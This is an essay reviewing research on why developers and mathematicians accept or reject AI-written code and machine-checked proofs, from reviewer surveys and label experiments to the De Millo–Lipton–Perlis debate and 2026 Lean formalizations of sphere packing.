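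Reviewers also wanted a person who understood the change. For AI-authored changes, 33.9 percent chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" as one of the most useful things to receive with a pull request, compared with 16.3 percent for human-authored changes. The share who wanted the name of a future maintainer hardly differed, so a name alone apparently doesn't meet this need. Most technical reasons for pausing a review were about equally common for both kinds of author. For example, weak or missing tests would make 47.7 percent of reviewers pause on a human-authored change and 46.9 percent on an AI-authored one.

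The survey probably overstates how much authorship itself matters. The question about human authors always came first, with the AI version on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast the two. They may also have pictured a small change from a colleague for the first question and a sprawling one from a stranger's AI agent for the second. An experiment can rule out this difference in imagined code by showing everyone the same code.

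### Experiments that change only the label

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which labelling a code revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted it. The researchers also varied how complex the code was and whether the revision was correct, which let them distinguish accepting a wrong revision from rejecting a right one. Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex.

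In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of labels, on 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether the author appeared to be junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. But engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author seemed to be junior.

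Earlier experiments had found a penalty for using AI. Butler and colleagues describe one by Gai and others at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9 percent less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8 percent of the participants used AI to write code, so familiarity may explain why the results differed. Another possible explanation is that some participants overlooked the disclosure, which was part of a short message above the code. Reviewers mentioned AI in their written feedback in 28 of 238 reviews when the author had disclosed using it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not.

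The wording of the label may also affect programmers' judgment. The Microsoft engineers saw a human author who had used a tool and was still accountable for the code. In a 2020 brain-imaging and eye-tracking experiment by Yu Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when a machine had supposedly made them by itself. In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, the label on the security patches also named a language model as the author, and there were signs of a bias against it.

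The experiments give little reason to think that experienced developers routinely reject code just because a machine wrote it. The low trust that Rahman and colleagues found probably comes more from the problems reviewers expect in AI-authored changes, such as missing context and nobody who can answer questions. If so, reviewers may still resist a change that comes with a proof but has the same problems.

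### Low trust and light checking

Developers' stated trust in AI has fallen while their use of it has grown. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 percent a year earlier, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43 to 33 percent. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that active distrust rose from 31 to 46 percent. Waters (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow Survey* that the company recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so the site's most active users were more likely to take part.

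Smaller studies suggest that trust depends on the task and on experience with the tool. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), users of Google's Gemini rated their general trust in it at about 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but their trust in it to write secure code at about 4.1. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on a large existing program. Their average trust rose in the first hour and was higher still after a ten-day project. By then, many also stressed that the tool needs a competent programmer to check and correct its work.

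Developers who distrust AI code often still check it lightly. Most of the 14 developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to an AI assistant, and only two noticed security problems without a hint from the researchers. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) analyzed 269 survey responses about tools that suggest a programmer's next edit, and found that developers often trust a suggestion because it looks plausible, without checking its security.

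*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who program with AI. Only a quarter read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1 percent had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most programmers could probably say the same about code from colleagues, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. Respondents who read carefully reported accepting buggy code less often. About half of those with eight or more years of experience read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less.

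Scientists who write programs for their research often don't know in advance what the right result looks like. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 527 accounts in which a researcher described one task done with AI. In 52.8 percent of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked. Three percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned a review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves, but not reliably to the checks they described.

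Many practitioners accept machine-written code with no proof and little testing. They may hold proved designs to a higher standard when the stakes are higher, but in everyday programming, accepting too much machine-written code seems at least as big a problem as accepting too little.

### Students with a verifier at hand

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, studied people who could check AI-written code with a proof tool. Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto each worked on two problems in Dafny, one about a queue and one about a search tree, with 30 minutes for each. They had the Dafny verifier for both problems and could use ChatGPT for one, chosen at random.

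The students scored 17.4 out of 20 on average with ChatGPT and 9.4 without it. Seven said they trusted its answers and seven said they did not. Of those who trusted it, three said its code was accurate and two said they could check its suggestions with Dafny. One student admitted to having little choice because they were uncomfortable with the language. The most common reason for distrust, which four students gave, was that ChatGPT made syntax errors. Two complained that it was overconfident when it was wrong.

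Carreira and colleagues suggest that students may remain sceptical of correct code if they do not fully understand it. ChatGPT gave one student in their study a correct solution to the tree problem, but the student did not recognise it as correct and asked for changes. The researchers could not tell why. Their own example is a different student, who scored zero without ChatGPT and 19 with it but still had little confidence in the solution. This example fits less well, because the solution did not pass the Dafny verifier and the student had good reason to doubt it.

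The experiment shows that a verifier helps some people trust code from a source they would otherwise doubt. It can't show how much the verifier raised trust, because every participant had it throughout, and two students are too few to show that people reject proved code they don't understand. Carreira and colleagues also found that when students had to write both the specification and the code with ChatGPT's help, they did worse on the specification, which Dafny can't check against the exercise.

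*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates a student's mathematical proof from ordinary language into Lean and reports which steps Lean has verified. When the system marked an entire proof as verified, students who had been unsure of it became more confident only after checking that each translated step matched what they had meant. One student, who had rated their confidence as 2 out of 5, was at first merely surprised. The students were right to wait, because Lean had verified the translation, and only they could tell whether it matched their proof.

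### Open-source projects that refuse AI contributions

Rahman and colleagues summarize research showing that open-source projects with a policy on AI-generated code generally permit it, provided that contributors disclose it and a person stays involved and accountable. The projects that refuse it altogether are exceptions, but they are useful to study because they wrote down their reasons.

Some projects restrict machine-written code because of copyright. NetBSD, a free operating system, decided in May 2024 to presume that code from a language model is "tainted", its term for code with doubtful licensing. Developers need written approval from the project's core team to add such code. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, banned AI-generated code in 2025. Contributors to QEMU must certify that they have the right to submit their code under its license. The project argued that they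 could not honestly certify this for AI output while the legal status of that output remained unsettled.

The objection to machine-written code is partly about accountability, since a person has to sign off on the code and take responsibility for it. The objection would apply equally to a flawless program, because a proof that code meets its specification does not show where the code came from or who owns it.

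Other projects also worry about their reviewers' time. The Servo browser engine project explained its ban on AI-generated contributions by saying that AI tools make it easy to produce large amounts of plausible code that contributors haven't understood or tested, and that reviewing it burdens volunteers with little time. The Gentoo Linux project banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024 for reasons of copyright, quality and ethics. Its ethical objections included AI's energy use. Gentoo's council added that it could revisit the ban if somebody presented a tool without these problems.

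Doubts about correctness do appear in these last two policies, under quality and security. A proof would help with them and might save reviewers time, because they wouldn't have to look for errors it rules out. They would still have to read the specification, decide whether the project needs the feature, and maintain the code afterwards. Proved code can pass such a review. The Linux and Python developers accepted verified cryptography on their own terms, but in both cases known people offered it and adapted it to the project.

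A project's ban on AI contributions is poor evidence that its maintainers distrust proofs. The bans were written with ordinary, unproved code in mind, and most of the reasons for them would still apply if every contribution came with a proof.

### Separating the author from the proof

Nearly all experiments so far have varied who seemed to have written the code. Very few have varied whether a proof came with it, and none appears to have asked professional programmers to accept or reject the same code with and without a proof.

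The closest evidence comes from an experiment on investment advice. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group was offered an AI adviser with no further information about its quality. The second was told that a well-known testing agency had certified the AI, and the third that the AI had been formally proved to function correctly. The fourth was offered a certified human adviser.

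| | No information | Certified AI | Proved AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

The proof had no significant effect on trust or on the amount invested. The higher median could easily have arisen by chance. The only significant difference in the table is in the last row, where people who had read about a proof felt they understood the adviser better than people who had no information. This is a little worrying, because the description of the proof told them almost nothing about how the adviser worked.

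The participants may have been sensible not to invest much more. The proof was supposed to show that the adviser respects a client's preferences, but an adviser can do that and still lose money. Programmers might also react differently, since they can read a specification and run the checker themselves. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that the word "proved" is enough to persuade people, but it provides little evidence about how experts would react.

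Two other studies show that what accompanies a machine's output can affect how people use it. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions with or without explanatory comments. The comments affected how much of the code the programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise, although comments don't change what code does. *Verified, not generated* (2026) found that students trusted AI study materials labeled "verified" because they knew the tutor who had checked them. Students might trust the label less if they didn't know the checker, and they might keep trusting it after the checking had become careless.

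To separate the effect of the author from the effect of the proof, researchers could give reviewers the same code in four versions. The label would name either a human or an AI as the author, and the code would come either with or without a machine-checked proof. Let A(author, evidence) be the share of reviewers who accept a version. The penalty for AI authorship is then

A(human, no proof) − A(AI, no proof)

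when there is no proof, and

A(human, proof) − A(AI, proof)

when there is one. The important question is how the penalty changes. Here are two possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

| | Human author | AI author | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| With proof, if reviewers mainly doubted correctness | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| With proof, if reviewers mainly objected to something else | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

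In the first outcome, the proof removes the objection to AI. In the second, the proof makes all code more acceptable but the objection to AI remains, so its cause is more likely to be unclear responsibility or missing design intent. Researchers could test whether unclear responsibility is the cause by adding a named person who promises to explain and maintain the code.

The reviewers should be able to read a specification, or the experiment will mostly measure their lack of training. The versions without a proof should come with something of similar length, such as test results, in case any extra material makes code look better. Each reviewer should see only one version of a given program, and the order should be random, which would avoid the main weakness of the survey by Rahman and colleagues.

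The experiment should also include programs that reviewers ought to reject. Code that violates its specification can't have a valid proof, so these programs would need specifications that are too weak, like the one that let a sorting routine return an empty list. If a proof made reviewers more willing to accept these programs as well as the good ones, they would be trusting the proof without checking what it proves.

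## Must a proof be understood to count?

A reviewer who accepts a program because its proof passed a proof checker is relying on reasoning she probably hasn't read, even if she has studied the specification carefully. Mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether that is good enough.

The best-known argument that a proof must be understood to count comes from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They predicted that program verification would fail because nobody would have good reason to believe its proofs. Two of them returned to the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI had released its 722 manuscripts.

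### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

De Millo and colleagues begin by observing that a proof alone does not settle much. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw for eleven years. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists proved contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could find no mistake in each other's work. The Japanese group began to reconsider only when a third group's proof supported the American result.

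In this account, belief in a theorem comes from what people do with its proof. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues and writes it up if they find it interesting. Referees read it, followed by a wider audience. Readers put the argument in their own words, simplify it, generalize the theorem and use it in other work. Each of these steps may expose a mistake, so confidence grows when none turns up. Nobody can read the roughly 200,000 theorems that mathematicians published each year at the time, so the ones examined this way are mostly simple and attractive.

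De Millo and colleagues argue that proofs of programs can't go through the social process by which mathematicians come to trust a theorem. These proofs are long because they deal with every detail, and dull because nearly every step is routine. Nobody will explain one to a friend or look for a more elegant version, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all.

They thought that proving small pieces and combining them would not help, because real software is not a collection of neat algorithms. The French national railway's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. Such software also changes constantly, and they saw no reason to expect a proof to still hold after even one line changed.

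They then imagine that a machine does the work. A programmer gives it a 300-line program and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". She still doesn't know the limits within which the program will work, or what it will do outside them. They doubt that she would ever see the message, because they think any large program would contain mistakes.

### A sorting program on the motorway

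The journal printed readers' letters that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Many readers were delighted, but W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher, was not. He compared verifiers to compilers. Programmers had once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, and some had resisted giving that job to compilers. Now people trusted compilers without reading their output, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

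He also denied that proofs about programs were too boring to share. A colleague had been trying to show that a short sorting program always stops. The program compares two neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If they are in order, it moves one place forward. If not, it swaps them and moves one place back, or forward if it is already at the start. It stops when it reaches the end of the list, but it isn't obvious that it ever gets there, because it keeps going back.

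Maurer had already driven off when he thought of counting all the pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that are far apart. He turned round to tell his colleague. If I is the program's position and U is the number of such pairs, the quantity to watch is

2U − I + 99

When the program moves forward without a swap, I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1 and therefore 2U by 2. If the program then moves back, I falls by 1, so the quantity falls by 1 overall. If it moves forward instead, the quantity falls by 3. The quantity is a whole number that falls at every step and can't go below zero while the program runs, so the program must stop.

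De Millo and colleagues replied that this supported their case, because the program was tiny and interesting. They doubted that Maurer would think as hard about a report generator inside an accounting program. Maurer estimated that proving a two-page check-writing program correct would cost about $10,000, and agreed that the proof was not worth the money.

Leslie Lamport also wrote to the journal. In his later notes on that letter, *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that the paper had argued only against the most naive advocates of verification, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them.

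De Millo and colleagues' predictions were wrong about what people could verify, but closer to right about how many would do it. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) lists verified hardware components, a verified compiler and verified parts of operating systems. It also points out that a formal proof can build on earlier theorems, as an ordinary proof does, instead of starting from first principles every time. But Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that formal methods are still uncommon in industry, even for medical devices and aircraft.

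### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians had already faced a version of this problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, explain how the proof works. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that it could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

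Appel and Haken proved the four-color theorem with the same strategy Kempe had tried, but they needed more than a thousand cases where he had used four, and they checked them by computer. In Donald MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of computing and proof, Appel recalls that one early audience split by age. People over forty could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, and people under forty could not believe a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations.

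The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem forced a change in the idea of proof. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, can in principle be written in formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. Nobody could go through all of this proof. Mathematicians trusted the part done by computer because of their experience with computers, just as scientists trust a laboratory result because of their experience with instruments. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem mathematicians knew partly by experiment.

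Secco and Pereira describe three replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's complicated argument is still a proof in the ordinary sense, even if I can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that long calculations by hand also rest on experience, so the computer had changed little. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that our knowledge of the theorem depends on experience, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Prawitz's answer seems the best of the three, because he admits that something changed without treating the change as a loss of reliability.

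Later work removed most of the reasons to doubt the four-color theorem. Robin Thomas and three colleagues published a simpler computer proof in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof checked by the kernel of the proof assistant Coq. But in 1998, a year after the simpler proof appeared, Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* still described the result as "not yet fully understood".

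The geometer and Fields medalist William Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. In a passage from his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which jasonhong quotes on an online forum, he says that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He regarded human understanding as what mathematicians produce.

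The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians find new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) discuss the oracle in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* and argue that a formally correct proof can be useless to mathematicians, while an incorrect attempt can be very valuable. Someone can accept these arguments and still believe the oracle's answers.

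### Ninety-nine percent certain

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof took about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computer data. According to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014), the *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. In 2003 they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was sound but could not verify all the computer calculations.

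Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that full publication of his proof took nearly eight years. Frustrated, he started a project to prove the conjecture formally, partly to bypass the referees, and expected it to take 20 years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017) reports that he and a large group of collaborators finished formalizing both the written argument and the computer calculations on August 10, 2014.

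The Kepler conjecture is an awkward case for De Millo and colleagues. The theorem was famous and easy to state, and expert readers spent years on the proof, so conditions favored the social process. Yet the proof was too much for "the ordinary social processes of mathematics", according to Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*. A formal proof then confirmed the result, which the readers had been unable to do. However, De Millo and colleagues held in 1979 that mathematical proofs make their theorems only probable, and by that standard the readers' 99 percent certainty might have been good enough.

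### Fetzer's physical computer

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer attacked program verification on different grounds from De Millo and colleagues. He thought they had confused formal proofs with the sketches that mathematicians publish, and that it didn't matter if nobody read a verification proof. He objected that a proof is about abstract objects, while a running program is a process in a physical machine. Logic is enough to prove what an algorithm does, but predicting what a piece of hardware will do requires experience, so he concluded that nobody could prove how a program will perform when a computer runs it.

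Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), gives the most helpful reply to Fetzer's argument. A mathematical model is distinct from the thing it describes, and people in program verification had sometimes confused the two. But the same gap exists in all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model of a bridge applies to the bridge to the extent that the model fits, and models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the computers. Fetzer's argument therefore rules out certainty about the machine but leaves room for well-founded confidence. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

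Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the objection works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of functional correctness, still test it. They test the proof's assumptions, the kernel's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its functions do what users expect. Testing can't replace the proof either. An experienced motorist can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but a program that passes many tests may still fail on one unusual input.

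Paulson thinks more highly of Avra Cohn's critique, published a year after Fetzer's, of exaggerated claims about what people had verified. Cohn had worked on proofs about VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence had developed for safety-critical uses and promoted as proved correct. She warned that a proof could cover models of the chip but not the chip itself or what its designers intended.

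According to MacKenzie's history, Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the design, sued the ministry in 1991 over its claims of proof. The company went out of business before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what "proof" meant as a promise to customers. The dispute shows that Fetzer's distinction can matter commercially, because buyers pay for chips but the proof is about a model of them.

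### The argument returns in 2026

In *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), the two surviving members of the original trio apply their argument to OpenAI's manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution of mathematics. They worry mainly that machines can now produce proofs with almost no effort, while people have limited time to read them. They group their objections under specification, regress and utility.

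Under specification, they argue that a formal proof is only as good as its definitions, and that good definitions take a long time to find. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

Euler's formula for solids is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square picture frame made of four beams has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Euler had not thought of such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to define the solids his formula applies to. DeMillo and Lipton fear that an AI system will get such a definition slightly wrong and correctly prove a different theorem.

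The danger is real, but Euler's formula is an odd example of it. If Euler had needed to write his theorem in Lean with a definition of a polyhedron that allowed shapes like picture frames, the theorem would have been false, and no sound checker would have accepted a proof. The failure might have led him to the missing condition much sooner.

Something similar happened to Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who believed he had solved a well-known problem about magic squares. He recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) that a referee doubted the proof without finding a mistake and suggested formalizing it. When Fukui tried this with the help of AI coding agents, he had to state one claim separately and saw that his manuscript had never proved it. Formalization helps less when a wrong definition makes a theorem too easy to prove, as happened with the sorting specification.

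DeMillo and Lipton make a regress argument that a checked proof only moves the need for trust elsewhere. The reader must trust the AI system that found the argument, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The summer's soundness bugs showed that the kernel could fail. If a false lemma got into a shared library, any statement could follow from it.

The first item on their list doesn't belong there. A checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who found it, so a reader doesn't have to trust the AI system's reasoning, though she must still consider whether the system exploited a bug. She can reasonably trust the rest without trusting it absolutely, especially when several independent kernels agree.

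De Millo, Lipton and Perlis took much the same view in 1979. When a reader, Harvey Abramson, asked who would verify the verifier, they answered that his point was technically correct but did not necessarily make verification meaningless. The new paper doesn't explain why the same point should now be so damaging.

False lemmas can also spread through mathematics that people have read. Fukui mentions the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. The error went unnoticed because hardly anyone checks a trusted author's technical arguments in detail. Hales, who values mathematics above all for its reliability, has good reason to want machines as well as people to check proofs.

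Fukui concludes that trust has moved. Once people have agreed on a formal statement, a kernel can check whether a proof establishes it, and anyone can run the kernel again. People still have to choose the statement beforehand and understand afterwards why it is true. When the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, public checks confirmed it within a day, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers. This answers DeMillo and Lipton's argument about regress better than their argument about specification, because the statement had been in Lean's library for years and many people had looked at it, while a new statement full of new definitions would not have had that scrutiny.

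DeMillo and Lipton's strongest argument is about utility. Even if the specification is right and the kernel is perfect, they ask, what use is a proof if no graduate student can learn a technique from it? As a test, they propose that an AI company pick one important result and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and take questions.

The test is a fair way to find out whether a result has added to human understanding, but a poor way to find out whether it is true. Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful in itself, because mathematicians can stop looking for counterexamples and build on it. Asperti and colleagues add that some simply stated theorems may have no simple proof. If only readable proofs counted, mathematicians could never accept those theorems.

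In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a middle position. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. In the tradition of Descartes, he says he does not *know* that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. On this view, a person can rely on a checked theorem while admitting that she has more to learn. But by his standard, mathematicians know fewer theorems than they might think, since they often accept published results without reading the proofs. Accepting a Lean certificate is a similar appeal to authority, though Lean is usually more reliable.

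### When people want the design to work

An engineer usually wants a controller for what it does. If a bridge opens safely, the crew of a waiting ship doesn't need to learn anything from the proof. Thurston wanted readable proofs because he saw understanding as the product of mathematics, but that reason doesn't carry over to most engineering.

De Millo and colleagues themselves gave an example that supports this, the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which engineers used for years because it worked better than an older version, although nobody had proved why. They thought the engineers were right, and held up engineering as a model for programming because engineers are willing to rely on things that people only partly understand. If engineers may use an algorithm that nobody understands on the grounds that it has worked so far, it would be strange to forbid them one that has also worked in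 trials and comes with a proof.

Their claim that nobody can justifiably believe an unread proof is also wrong. Maurer's comparison with compilers has held up, and people now have good evidence that proved code contains very few of the faults its proof rules out.

De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof is valuable only if people derive the specification and the program independently, and that point still holds. In practice, engineers fixing a failed program sometimes change the specification to match, so neither is an independent check on the other. This can happen within minutes when one AI agent writes both. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described is a sensible remedy if people apply it to the specification, which is often far shorter than the proof and which the people affected have a reason to read. Rijkswaterstaat did something similar when its acceptance tests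 at the Algera complex exposed a missing requirement, which it then added to its own list.

They also warned that people who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect and cited Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs. Its designers had made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because they expected every program to be verified. Fetzer's objection explains why that was unwise, since a sensor or memory chip can fail even if the program is perfect. Engineers who install a proved bridge controller should therefore keep the emergency stop and test it regularly.

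## What did mathematicians do with the machine-checked proofs of 2026?

In 2026 mathematicians had to decide what to do with several large proofs that Lean had accepted but no person had read in full. Their response offers a rough natural experiment on why practitioners reject provably correct designs. An engineer who rejects a synthesized controller may doubt its specification, compiler or sensors, and an observer can rarely tell which doubt matters most. For the most important of the 2026 proofs, checking soon removed nearly all doubt about correctness, so any remaining objections must have had another cause.

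### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

The first case concerned a theorem that people already believed. The sphere packing problem asks how much of space equal spheres can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions, where the best arrangement puts the centres on a regular grid called the E₈ lattice. The lattice has one centre per unit of volume, and each sphere has radius √2/2. A sphere of radius r in eight dimensions has volume π⁴r⁸/24, and here r⁸ = 1/16, so the spheres fill

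π⁴/384 ≈ 0.254

of the space, or about a quarter. To show that no arrangement does better, Viazovska used a result by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, which turns certain functions f into upper limits on the density. The function must not be positive anywhere at distance 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, must never be negative. The density is then at most

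f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½)

Viazovska found a "magic" function for which this limit is exactly π⁴/384. The work won her a Fields Medal in 2022.

In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska started the Sphere Packing project to write the proof in Lean. They worked in private until the project was ready for outside contributors, and Viazovska announced it at a workshop in Edinburgh that May. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) write in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that the aim was a proof people could read, maintain and reuse. They quote the logician Jeremy Avigad, who wrote that the correctness of the result "was never in doubt". The participants wanted to understand the result better and to build libraries for later work.

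The startup Math, Inc. began working with them in November 2025. Its AI system, Gauss, translates written mathematics into Lean and fills in the proofs. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, Gauss proved everything still missing in dimension 8 in five days, which the human team had expected to take another six months. It then formalized the solution in dimension 24 in two weeks, starting from only the published paper.

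Sources differ on the size of the code. Hariharan and colleagues write that Gauss expanded the eight-dimensional project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and that a later clean-up reduced it to 60,000. Scientific American reports about 120,000 lines for dimension 24, which roughly fits Math, Inc.'s total of 200,000 for both dimensions. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives more than 200,000 for dimension 24 alone, but that figure is probably the total for both.

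Hariharan told Scientific American that his team had planned to turn part of the formalization into an undergraduate's thesis. "AI is disruptive," he said. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. admitted that the company had not fully considered the consequences, and said he could see why outsiders thought it had kept its progress secret. The two teams kept working together, and Poiroux is a co-author of the paper by Hariharan and colleagues.

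That paper accepts the proof as correct but criticises the code. Gauss introduced many small definitions with few or no supporting lemmas, so others could not easily use them. It repeated the same steps in different places instead of stating them once. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it. The team was still working out how closely Gauss had followed their planned argument.

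Lean users had noticed some of this before. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) asked for reactions to an earlier formalization. One user congratulated the company, and another, Matthew Ballard, remarked on the "monster proof bodies".

### Why a library turns down correct code

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, gives the broadest version of the objection in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He argues that a proof nobody can understand adds nothing to the shared body of mathematics, even if it is correct. He says Gauss's code has no intelligible interface, meaning clear definitions and general lemmas that other people can build on.

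Bessis quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who calls the missing step canonization. It turns a one-off formalization into library mathematics, which has to be general, efficient and compatible with the rest of the library. Canonization often changes the definitions and sometimes the statement of the theorem. Kontorovich describes it as extremely difficult and slow.

Gauss's code for the sphere packing proof shows why generality matters. The proof needs the Fourier transforms of some Gaussian functions, which are shaped like bell curves. Gauss proved the formula only for the widths the proof needed, although Mathlib already had the general result. Someone who needs a different width can't use Gauss's version, and every duplicate makes the library harder to search and repair.

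Mathlib's rules also reflect how often the library changes. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of 1.9 million lines in which people constantly rename, generalize and move things. Before human review, programs called linters look for common problems so that reviewers can spend their time on larger questions. Each file also needs a summary of its contents.

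One linter flags proofs that are likely to break. The Lean command "simp" tries many known simplifications, while "rw" replaces one specific expression with another. Suppose a proof uses "simp" and then "rw" on the result. If someone later adds a new simplification to Mathlib, "simp" may leave a different expression, and "rw" will no longer find the one it needs. The theorem is still true, but the file doesn't compile and a volunteer has to fix it. A maintainer who rejects a long, brittle proof may therefore still be entirely convinced that it is correct.

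Hariharan and colleagues say that Mathlib already includes one ingredient of the magic function from their project, the series E₂. Gauss's complete proof was in an archived pull request, and the team was cleaning up the code to meet Mathlib's standards.

Bessis doubted that anyone would do this work, because Math, Inc. had already taken the credit for being first. He quoted Patrick Massot, an expert on formalized mathematics, who predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects. The sphere packing team has so far proved this too pessimistic. But its members had started the project themselves and still wanted a readable proof, and a newcomer would have less reason to tidy up a machine's proof.

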